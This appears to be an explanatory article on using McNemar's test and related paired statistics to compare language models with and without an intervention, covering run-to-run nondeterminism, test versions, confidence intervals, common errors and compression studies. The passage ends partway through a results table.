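# McNemar's test and repeated-measures ANOVA for comparing language models on paired tasks and repeated runs

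## What is being compared when a language model is run with and without an intervention?

McNemar's test and repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA) are statistical tests for paired data, meaning measurements of the same items under two or more conditions. McNemar's test applies to outcomes with only two values, such as pass and fail, and repeated-measures ANOVA applies to numerical outcomes, such as the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers applied both tests to people for decades before language models existed, and they suit language models rather well. As Wang points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a model can answer the same question any number of times without remembering earlier attempts, which a person cannot do.

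Researchers usually compare a language model with and without an intervention, such as a tool or a new prompt, to find out whether the intervention makes the model better at a job. *SWE-Edit* (2026) is a typical case. It tests a coding agent, a language model that works through a programming job step by step, running commands and reading the results. The intervention is an editor, a second model that writes the changes into the files. The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from software repositories, where automated tests decide whether a fix passes. Over three runs, the agent solved 72.0% of the problems with the editor and 69.9% without it, a gap of about ten problems.

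Each of those problems is a *task*, and N is the number of tasks. Each way of running the model, with or without the editor, is a *condition*, and the condition without the editor is the *baseline*. One attempt at one task in one condition is a *run*, and K is the number of runs per task in each condition. In this example, N is 500 and K is 3.

Somebody who reads "72.0 against 69.9" may want to know any of three things:

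1. Did this set of runs come out better with the editor?
2. Did the editor raise the agent's chance of solving these 500 tasks?
3. Would it raise the agent's chance on new tasks of the same kind?

Subtracting the results of the two conditions shows that these runs came out better with the editor. The other questions concern the *success probability* for each task and condition, the chance that a fresh run passes, which nobody observes directly. The researcher sees only the *success rate*, the share of the K runs that passed. An agent that solves a task in two runs out of three has a success rate of 67%, but its success probability might be 40% or 90%. To judge whether the editor raised the success probabilities on these tasks, the researcher must infer what further runs would show. To judge whether it would help on new tasks, the researcher must also consider how these 500 were selected.

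### Why the same task can pass once and fail the next time

The most obvious source of variation is sampling. A language model builds its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-service agent that looks up an order with probability 0.64 and escalates the case to a human with probability 0.20. One draw decides which action the agent takes, and everything it does afterwards builds on that action. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same input should always give the same output.

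Even at temperature 0, a language model often gives different answers when the same prompt is run again. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, tested five models that companies host on their own servers, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions drawn at random from two common benchmarks. In February 2025, they ran each model on each set ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws). Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions in a logic set, but on only half of the questions in college mathematics.

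In the same study, Atil and colleagues report a gap of "up to 70%" between best and worst possible performance. To get the best possible score, they counted a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and to get the worst, they counted it as wrong if any run got it wrong. Mixtral-8x7B, for instance, had a median score of 31.5% in college mathematics, with a best possible score of 75% and a worst of 3%. No single run scored 70 points below another, so the 15-point figure is the relevant one for comparing two single runs.

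When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest Llama model on their own hardware, without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared. This suggested that the variation came from how companies serve the models, though the team could only speculate about the mechanism. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks.

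The company sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

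Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text through a small model alone, then alone again as a control, then in a batch of 32. The two solitary runs always agreed. In the batch, the top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, each time where the top two scores were almost equal. Such changes are rare, but a single one can alter the rest of an answer. On school mathematics problems, with a lower-precision number format and without the paper's proposed remedy, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the solitary and batched runs.

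Differences in wording between runs can change the score, and with coding agents they often do, because outputs are long and each command changes what the agent sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve agent configurations, running each ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Although nothing changed between runs of the same configuration, the gap between its best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. One agent at temperature 0 solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. A researcher who ran that agent once without a new tool and once with it could have reported a five-point gain even if the tool had no effect.

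*WatchPoint* (2026) happens to include what amounts to the same experiment. It compares a coding model alone with the same model plus a simulated user who gives feedback only after a failed first attempt. The model therefore made its first attempts under identical conditions in both setups, at temperature 0. On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one first attempt passed and the other failed.

### The vocabulary of a test

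A statistical test is a way to judge whether this kind of luck could plausibly explain a difference. Its terms are easiest to learn from the example of a coin toss.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that an intervention has no effect. When the intervention is giving a language model a tool, this can mean either that the tool changes no task's success probability (the *per-task null*) or that the mean change over the population of tasks is zero (the *average null*). The distinction starts to matter once the model runs each task several times.

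The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin flipped ten times lands on the same side nine or more times with probability 22/1,024, so nine heads in ten flips has a p-value of about 0.02. This is not the probability that the coin is fair, since a coin from a bank would probably still be an ordinary coin after that result.

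By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. A *false positive* is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Someone who tests 100 useless tools at this threshold should expect about five to look effective.

*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when there is an effect of a given size. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and we test the null hypothesis that it is fair. With ten flips, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least nine land on the same side, which happens about 15% of the time. With 100 flips, the power is about 98%. A nonsignificant result from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

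The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. If a model can answer half of all questions of some kind, its score on a random 100 of them will typically be about 5 points away from 50%, so the standard error is 5 points. With reasonably large samples, a 95% *confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, so a score of 50% on those 100 questions gives an interval from about 40% to 60%. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals made this way would contain the true value.

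### Prediction noise and data noise

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the experiment were repeated, and a language model experiment can be repeated with new runs on the same tasks or with new tasks. *Prediction noise* is variation in a model's answers to the same task across runs, while *data noise* is variation due to which tasks were drawn. More runs on the same tasks average out prediction noise but do not reduce data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that each answer a question the same way on every run, so prediction noise is zero. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second is better on those 100 questions, but another 100 could easily reverse the order.

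Data noise matters when comparing runs with and without an intervention because an intervention can help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code, with ten runs per version on each of 27 tasks. The outcome is the number of tokens the agent reads, not whether it passes. Cleaner code reduced that number on 16 tasks and increased it on 11, with changes ranging from −47% to +44%. A different sample of 27 tasks might well have given a different overall result.

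The kind of noise a researcher measures determines which question the result can answer. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) states that its intervals cover run-to-run variation on a fixed set of tasks and do not extend to new ones. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on 32 web applications, gives the same warning about its standard deviations over three runs, and adds that three runs give only a coarse estimate of the spread. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that intervals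 for generalized accuracy are wider, and that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The editor in *SWE-Edit* may be in that position. The paper argues that the 2.1-point gain is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.0 with the editor because all three runs solved the same percentage of tasks. But the runs may not have solved the same tasks, and Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on this benchmark, so the zero spread is probably partly due to chance. More importantly, the spread between runs does not include data noise. A rule of thumb from Wang puts the combined standard error of such a difference at about 2 points with one run per task. Even if all of that were prediction noise, averaging three runs would only reduce it to about 1.2 points, so the gain is at most 1.8 standard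 errors, slightly below the conventional threshold of 1.96. The rule is rough, but the evidence that the editor helps on these 500 tasks looks stronger than the evidence that it would help on others.

### What makes the comparison fair

The easiest improvement is to use the same tasks in both conditions and compare the results task by task, which is called a *paired comparison*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the gap. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two typical models with scores around 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 in an unpaired comparison, and by about 8 points in a paired one.

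Pairing removes differences in task difficulty and nothing else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that without repeated runs an observed difference mixes the change under test with variation from the model, the infrastructure and the order of the tasks. Repetition helps with the part that varies at random. It does not help with anything that differs systematically between the conditions, and this the researcher has to hold fixed:

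- **The model version.** A provider can update a model or the servers behind it, so both conditions need the same version, over the same period.
- **The scorer.** The same tests or the same grading instructions should judge every run. If people or another model do the grading, they should not know which condition an output came from.
- **Time and step limits.** A tool may slow the agent down and cause more timeouts. That is part of the tool's effect, and a longer limit for the tool condition alone would amount to a second intervention.
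- **The surroundings.** Web pages, databases and files left over from earlier runs can all change what an agent sees. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots or recorded tool outputs, and a fresh environment for each run deals with the leftovers.

The order of the runs also matters. If all the baseline runs take place on a quiet Sunday and all the tool runs on a busy Monday, server load will differ, which changes batch sizes and perhaps the number of timeouts. No later analysis can separate the effect of the day from the effect of the tool. The researcher can avoid this by interleaving the runs, either alternating baseline and tool runs within each task or putting them in random order, so that slow changes in the service affect both conditions about equally.

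A shared random seed is a weak basis for pairing run 1 with a tool to run 1 without it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) fed identical random numbers to two Llama models answering the same multiple-choice questions, and needed up to 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between them equally well. But the prompts were identical and each answer was a single letter. The paper's proofs also cover only one-token answers, and for questions with more than two options they require the models to have similar next-token probabilities. A tool usually adds its description to the prompt, which changes those probabilities from the start. Once the two outputs differ, the same random number selects among different continuations, so sharing it no longer pairs the runs. On a hosted service, batching can also make the outputs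 differ.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that the average difference is the same with or without a shared seed. However, a shared seed does not, in general, turn two runs into a matched pair. Run 1 with the tool is no more closely related to the baseline's run 1 than to its run 2. The tests rely on pairing the two conditions of the same task.

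## How does McNemar's test work when each task is run once?

The simplest paired comparison has one run per task in each condition. Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 tasks, once without a tool and once with it, and the pass rate rises from 62% to 73%. Each task then belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the model passed it both times, neither time, only with the tool or only without it. These invented results will serve as an example:

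| | Passed with the tool | Failed with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed without the tool | 55 | 7 | 62 |
| Failed without the tool | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The 18 tasks that the model passed only with the tool are the *gains* (b), and the 7 that it passed only without the tool are the *losses* (c). Together, these 25 tasks are the *discordant pairs*. The other 75 tasks had the same outcome in both conditions.

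The model passed 55 + 18 tasks with the tool and 55 + 7 without it. The 55 cancels when we subtract, so the difference in pass rate is (b − c)/N = (18 − 7)/100, or 11 percentage points. Tasks with the same outcome in both conditions therefore provide no evidence about which condition is better, but they affect the size of the difference because they count towards N. If the same 18 gains and 7 losses had come from 1,000 tasks, the evidence that the tool helps at all would be just as strong, but the improvement would be only 1.1 points.

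McNemar's test is a way to judge whether luck could plausibly produce such an imbalance between gains and losses. It comes from the psychologist Quinn McNemar, who in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947) presented two formulas for comparing percentages from the same people or items, and pointed out that one has a chi-square equivalent.

### Why a discordant pair is like a coin toss

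Discordant pairs appear even when the model and prompt stay the same. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the model Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed problems twice with the same prompt. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 problems, 4 in one direction and 3 in the other. Because these discordant pairs split about evenly, they are not evidence of a difference between the runs.

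Discordant pairs should split about evenly between gains and losses when the intervention has no effect. The chance of a gain on a task is the chance that the model passes with the tool, minus the chance that it passes both times. The chance of a loss is the chance that it passes without the tool, minus the chance that it passes both times. The difference between the chances of a gain and a loss is therefore the change in the task's success probability. Under the per-task null this change is zero, so a discordant pair is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. For example, if the success probability is 80% in both conditions, two independent runs produce a gain 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8) and a loss 16% of the time.

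The same coin-flip model applies to the average null if the tasks are drawn at random from some population. If the mean change over that population is zero, a randomly drawn task is as likely to become a gain as a loss. So with one run per condition, the researcher does the same calculation for either null hypothesis.

This also explains why the test works for a model that always gives the same answer. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies it to models that always pick the most likely token and had to turn 635 rules into workflows. If such a model's answers never vary, a single discordant pair is enough to refute the per-task null, because the outcome on that task has certainly changed. The only randomness is then in the choice of tasks, and the test concerns the average null.

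Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, argues that a hypothesis test is necessary only if the tasks are a sample from a wider population, because the gap on these exact tasks is fixed. That holds only for a model without prediction noise.

### From coin tosses to a p-value

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) includes a small example in which a repair method, tested on 20 tasks, fixes 8 that the baseline got wrong and breaks 1 that the baseline got right. If each of these nine discordant pairs were equally likely to be a fix or a break, there would be 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences. One of them has no breaks and nine have exactly one, so the chance of a result at least this favourable to the repair method is 10/512. We double this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction, which gives a p-value of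 20/512 ≈ 0.039.

The *exact* McNemar test is a binomial test on the discordant pairs. For 18 gains and 7 losses, the chance of 18 or more heads in 25 fair coin tosses is 0.0216, and doubling it gives a two-sided p = 0.043.

Doubling makes the test *two-sided*. A researcher who cares about only one direction can skip it. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) does this to test whether a cheaper version of a model has become less accurate. The researcher has to choose the direction before seeing the results, because choosing it after seeing which condition won halves the p-value without justification.

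The binomial calculation was tedious before computers, and the usual approximation is much quicker. In 25 fair tosses the expected number of heads is 12.5, with a standard deviation of √25/2 = 2.5. Eighteen gains are 5.5 above the expected number, or 2.2 standard deviations. In general this distance is (b − c)/√(b + c), and squaring it gives McNemar's chi-square statistic:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 11²/25 = 4.84

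If the null hypothesis is true and there are enough discordant pairs, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. It therefore exceeds 3.84 (1.96²) about 5% of the time. A statistic of 4.84 has a p-value of 0.028.

That is lower than the exact p-value of 0.043 because the normal curve is continuous, while the number of gains is always a whole number. A *continuity correction*, which the psychologist Allen Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring. In the example, this gives 10²/25 = 4.0 and a p-value of 0.046, close to the exact value.

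The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed result, while the exact p-value counts all of it. Both include the full probability of more extreme results. The probability of exactly 18 heads in 25 tosses is 0.0143, so subtracting half of this on each side reduces the p-value from 0.043 to 0.029.

| Version | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 11²/25 = 4.84 | 0.028 |
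| Continuity-corrected | 10²/25 = 4.00 | 0.046 |
| Exact | 2 × 0.0216 | 0.043 |
| Mid-p | 0.0433 − 0.0143 | 0.029 |

All four are below 0.05, so the choice of version does not change the verdict on this table.

### What the pairing adds

A researcher who had only the totals, 62 of 100 and 73 of 100, would probably use an ordinary test for two proportions. That test gives p = 0.10, so the improvement no longer looks significant.

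Both tests use the same 11-point difference but estimate the noise differently. The ordinary test treats the two scores as results on two separate sets of 100 tasks, so the second set might happen to be easier. The average pass rate in the example is 67.5%. If the two attempts in each pair were independent, one would pass and the other fail with probability 2 × 0.675 × 0.325, so we would expect about 44 discordant pairs. There were only 25, because the model tends to pass the same tasks in both conditions. In effect, the ordinary test divides 11² by 44, which gives a chi-square of 2.8, while McNemar's test divides it by 25, which gives 4.8.

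Pairing matters more when the two conditions are more similar. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, two versions of a model both score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the questions. Ignoring the pairing would make the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large.

An unpaired test on paired data therefore usually rejects too rarely. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, a simulation study of matched patients in medicine, found the same pattern. With no true effect and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the unpaired chi-square test rejected less than 4% of the time in 14 of 20 scenarios, while McNemar's test rejected at least 4% of the time in all 20. Because the unpaired test rejects too rarely, it also misses more real effects.

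The totals alone don't determine the paired result. Pass rates of 62% and 73% on 100 tasks could come from 11 gains and no losses, or from 38 gains and 27 losses. The chi-square version of the test gives p = 0.001 in the first case and p = 0.17 in the second. Readers can run the test only if a paper publishes the outcome of every task, or at least the four counts.

### How large is the effect?

A p-value of 0.028 does not tell us whether the tool is worth having. For that we need the difference and its confidence interval. The standard error of a paired difference is

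√(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N = √(25 − 1.21)/100,

or 4.9 points. The 95% interval is 11 ± 1.96 × 4.9, so it runs from 1.4 to 20.6 points. The tool might be a major improvement or barely noticeable, and 100 tasks are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

This simple interval can be very inaccurate when there are few discordant pairs or nearly all of them are in the same direction. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, gives the example of 98 gains, no losses and 2 ties, where the upper limit is an impossible 100.7 points. Newcombe also calculated that, across 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs, the simple 95% interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average. A better interval, which Newcombe built from separate intervals for the two pass rates and an adjustment for their correlation, averaged 97%.

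The better method gives an interval of 1.2 to 20.5 points for our example, so the choice of method makes little difference here. It is safer when the table is small or lopsided. The study that ran Opus 5 twice uses a Newcombe interval alongside the exact test to compare two prompts.

The ratio of gains to losses is also informative. In the example it is 18/7, or about 2.6, so the tool rescued 2.6 tasks for every one it spoiled. This says something that the 11 points do not: 11 gains and no losses would produce the same difference, but a tool that never spoils a task is a different product from one that breaks 7 tasks out of 100. (With a single run per condition, of course, some of those gains and losses are just luck.)

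The *odds* of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Fay (2020) shows in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* that if an intervention multiplies these odds by the same factor on every pair, b/c estimates that factor. It is easy to misread b/c as the ratio of pass rates, which here is only 73/62, or 1.18.

Fay's method also gives an interval for the ratio, and this interval always agrees with the exact test. The method takes an exact interval for the share of gains among discordant pairs, here 18 of 25, and converts it to odds, giving about 1.02 to 7.3. This barely excludes 1, the value at which gains and losses would be equally likely, which is consistent with the p-value of 0.043.

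### Which version should a researcher use?

The traditional advice is to use the exact test for small samples and the chi-square version for large ones. A common rule of thumb sets the cutoff at 25 discordant pairs, while the evaluation tool in *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) switches to the exact test below 10. Both rules are based on the idea that the exact test is the gold standard and the other versions approximate it.

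Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, disagree. They calculated false-positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, varying the success probability and how strongly the two outcomes in a pair are associated. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The chi-square version averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% throughout. These averages include many scenarios with success probabilities near 0 or 1, where discordant pairs are rare, so rates in a typical study would be closer to 5%.

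The exact test is so conservative because its p-value changes in jumps. With 25 discordant pairs, a split of 18 to 7 is just enough for significance at the 0.05 level, and chance produces a split at least that uneven 4.3% of the time. With 24 pairs, 17 to 7 gives p = 0.064, so significance requires 18 to 6, and chance produces a split at least that uneven only 2.3% of the time. With five or fewer discordant pairs, the exact test cannot reach significance, since even five gains and no losses give p = 0.0625.

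The mid-p test's false-positive rate slightly exceeds 5% for some numbers of discordant pairs, but is closer to 5% on average. With 24 discordant pairs, the test rejects at 17 to 7, which gives a false-positive rate of 6.4%. However, nobody knows before the experiment how many discordant pairs there will be. Fagerland and colleagues averaged over all the possible numbers, and the excesses and shortfalls balanced out in every scenario.

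Because the exact test is conservative, it needs more pairs than the chi-square or mid-p version to reach the same power. For a true difference of 25 points, Fagerland and colleagues found that 80% power required an average, across several settings, of 42 pairs with the chi-square version, 43 with mid-p, 49 with the exact test and 50 with the continuity correction. They generally recommend mid-p, or the chi-square version if a false-positive rate slightly above the nominal level is acceptable. They advise against the exact test and the continuity correction in any situation.

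Language model benchmarks often have more than 100 tasks, and Kotawala simulated benchmarks with 500. The simulations compare the same four versions and a *paired bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws tasks at random from the actual results, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. It rejects the null hypothesis if the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero. Kotawala ran 1,500 trials in each of five settings, with accuracies between 50% and 90% and correlations between the two models from none to strong. To measure power, Kotawala set the true difference in each setting so that the standard formula predicted 80%.

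| Version | Average (highest) false-positive rate, Fagerland and colleagues | Largest deviation from a 5% false-positive rate, Kotawala | Median power, Kotawala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.3% (5.4%) | 0.9 points | 79% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% (3.6%) | 1.1 points | 76% |
| Exact | 2.0% (3.7%) | 1.1 points | 76% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% (4.95%) | 0.8 points | 79% |
| Paired bootstrap | not included | 0.9 points | 79% |

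The false-positive rates in Kotawala's simulations differ too little to distinguish the versions of the test. With 1,500 trials, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so deviations of around one point could be mostly simulation noise. The power results point in the same direction as those of Fagerland and colleagues, but the exact test typically loses less power, only three points. The loss was larger in the least favourable setting, where the exact and corrected versions fell about 10 points short of the 80% power target and the other three fell 5 or 6 points short. The important quantity is the number of discordant pairs, which is small even on a benchmark of 500 tasks if the two models nearly always agree.

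Kotawala also reports a real comparison in which the choice of version determines whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. Two open models, gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B, differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 multiple-choice questions about how a short description continues. Gemma-7b alone answered 295 questions correctly, and Llama-3-8B alone answered 249 correctly. The chi-square and mid-p versions both give p = 0.049, while the exact test gives p = 0.054. Of the seven closest pairs that Kotawala examined, this was the only one on which the versions disagreed.

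Concluding that gemma-7b is better according to one test and not according to another would be silly, because the evidence is the same and all the p-values are borderline. A researcher who tries several versions of the test can report whichever one gives a p-value below 0.05, so researchers should choose the version before they see the results.

Which version of the test is used often depends on the software's default. According to R Documentation's *McNemar's Chi-squared Test for Count Data*, the standard function in R applies the continuity correction unless the user turns it off. The function in the Python library statsmodels runs the exact test by default. On our example, R would therefore return a p-value of 0.046 and Python 0.043, while the versions that Fagerland and colleagues recommend give 0.028 and 0.029. Recent papers on language models vary too. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical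 Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction, while the workflow study uses the exact test because that test needs no large-sample approximation.

The mid-p test seems the best default for one run per task. It has nearly the power of the chi-square version, and its false positive rate never exceeded the nominal level in Fagerland's scenarios. The exact test makes sense where a guaranteed limit on false positives matters more than power, such as when a result will trigger an expensive decision. There is little reason to use the continuity correction now that a computer can do the exact calculation instantly.

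### When the test applies

McNemar's test requires an outcome with two values. If the scorer awards marks from 0 to 10, a researcher can count 7 and above as a pass, but this discards information. Two models that score 2 and 6 on a task are treated as tied, while two that score 6 and 7 are treated as different. Unless the researcher fixes the cutoff in advance, they can also choose the one that gives the most favorable result.

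Both outcomes in each pair must come from the same task. Agents often finish tasks in a different order each time, so a script that matches two result files line by line can pair unrelated tasks. The mistake is hard to notice because the totals stay the same. In our example, the difference would still be 11 points, but the number of discordant pairs would rise from 25 to about 44, and the advantage of pairing would be lost. Matching results by task identifier prevents this.

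Missing outcomes are a more serious risk because R's `mcnemar.test` silently removes incomplete pairs. Suppose the tool makes the agent time out on five tasks that it passes without the tool, and the researcher records these runs as blank. The test then omits five tasks that count against the tool, which makes the tool look better than it is. A timeout should be recorded as a failure if it would be a failure for the user.

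The tasks must also be independent of one another, but the two runs on the same task can be correlated, because the coin-toss argument holds however strong that correlation is. To see why the tasks must be independent, suppose a researcher accidentally enters every task in our example twice. The counts become 36 gains and 14 losses, chi-square doubles to 9.68, and the p-value drops from 0.028 to 0.002, even though the researcher has no new data.

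Near-duplicate tasks also make the p-value too small, though less visibly, and so does pooling results over models. *SudoBench* (2026) tests ten models on the same 45 pairs of scenarios and reports a separate test for each model, because pooling would count every scenario ten times. In *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a medical study, each patient and a relative answered several questions on each topic. The study uses an adjusted version of McNemar's test because the ordinary one might underestimate the standard error. Benchmarks with several questions about one document or repository need similar adjustments.

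McNemar's test compares exactly two conditions. A researcher with a baseline and three tools can run it on each pair of conditions, but each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to compare three or more conditions at once.

### Common errors

One mistake is to fill the table with each model's pass and fail totals, such as 62 passes and 38 failures in the first row and 73 passes and 27 failures in the second. McNemar's test uses the two off-diagonal cells, so the software treats 38 and 73 as the discordant counts and returns a meaningless chi-square of 11.0 and p-value below 0.001. Researchers can catch this mistake by checking that the four cells add up to the number of tasks. Here they add up to 200, but there are only 100 tasks.

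Another mistake is to build the correct table and then run the wrong chi-square test on it. The usual chi-square test for a two-by-two table tests for *independence*. On our table, it tests whether the model is more likely to pass a task with the tool if it also passed that task without the tool. This is nearly always true, because some tasks are easier than others. The test gives a chi-square of 20.4 and a tiny p-value, but it would give the same result if we swapped the gains and losses, so that the tool lowered the pass rate by 11 points.

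Albert (2017), in *Biostatistics*, applies McNemar's test and the independence test to data from 156 back-surgery patients. Before surgery, 40% could walk more than 500 metres, and afterwards 51% could. McNemar's test gives a chi-square of 5.07 (p = 0.024). The independence test gives 12.2 (p = 0.0005), but this is evidence that patients who could walk far before the operation were more likely to do so afterwards, not that the surgery works.

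A paired difference can be significant even when the two models' separate confidence intervals overlap, though many readers take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. In our example, the standard 95% intervals for the pass rates overlap considerably, at about 52% to 71% and 64% to 81%, yet the paired difference is significant. Each interval includes the uncertainty about how hard these tasks happen to be, most of which cancels in a paired comparison. The workflow study's separate intervals extend 15 to 25 points on either side, and the study warns against judging comparisons by whether they overlap.

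The most serious mistake is probably to read a non-significant result as proof that two conditions are equal. Suppose the tool had produced 14 gains and 11 losses. The difference would be 3 points, with a p-value of 0.55 and a 95% interval from about −7 to 13. These data would be compatible with no effect, a substantial improvement or a serious deterioration. Kotawala likewise argues that two models on a leaderboard are not equal just because the benchmark is too small to resolve the gap between them.

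Showing that a cheaper model is no worse than the baseline requires a *non-inferiority test*. The researcher first chooses an acceptable drop in score, say 5 points. The null hypothesis is that the true drop is at least that large. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a standard test of this kind for paired binary outcomes, along with a matching confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval for the score difference lies above −5 points. A model with 14 gains and 11 losses on 100 tasks scores 3 points higher than the baseline but would still fail, because the interval extends down to −7.

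## What has McNemar's test detected in real model comparisons?

Engineers make language models cheaper to run by storing their numbers in fewer bits (*quantisation*) or removing some of their weights (*pruning*), but either change can make a model slightly worse. Kübler and colleagues look for evidence that the compressed model is worse than the original, whereas a non-inferiority test is used to show that it is good enough.

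They tested two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small 3.1, and a pruned version of another 8-billion-parameter Llama. The six benchmarks have 25,282 questions in total, ranging from 541 questions on following instructions to 12,032 on academic subjects in MMLU-Pro. They left out the 5,000 maths questions for the 70B model because a problem with reading its answers gave even the original model a score near zero.

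They also ran the unmodified 8B model four more times. One run repeated the same command, and the others used different serving software, one graphics processor instead of eight, or an older type of processor. In theory, none of this should affect a model's answers at temperature 0, so these runs show how many gains and losses appear when nothing relevant has changed.

### Testing in one direction

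Kübler and colleagues use the one-sided exact test, so only an excess of losses counts as evidence. This gives the test more power to detect harm, but it can't detect an improvement. Their paper swaps the letters used here, so b counts losses and c counts gains.

That is a good trade-off for a compressed model. An engineer will deploy the cheaper model if its accuracy stays the same or rises. Only a drop would change the decision, and the engineer knows this before seeing any results.

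A new tool or prompt is different, because the researcher hopes for an improvement but may get a decline. In one experiment in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 300 planning problems into a formal language and then reviewed and rewrote its own translations. The review fixed 2 translations and broke 31, so accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.0%. A one-sided test for improvement would give a p-value of almost 1, and the researcher could conclude only that there was no evidence of a benefit. The two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 1 in 8 million, which is very strong evidence of harm.

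### Harmless changes and real damage

The table shows nine of the 17 comparisons. The "8-bit cache" versions store the model's intermediate results for earlier text in 8 bits instead of 16, and also do part of the calculation in 8 bits.

| Model and change | Gains | Losses | Change in accuracy (points) | Discordant pairs | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command again | 168 | 163 | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
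| Llama 8B, older processors | 363 | 327 | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | 1,106 | 1,095 | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,042 | 1,241 | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,378 | 1,816 | −1.73 | 12.6% | < 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 395 | 453 | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 362 | 485 | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
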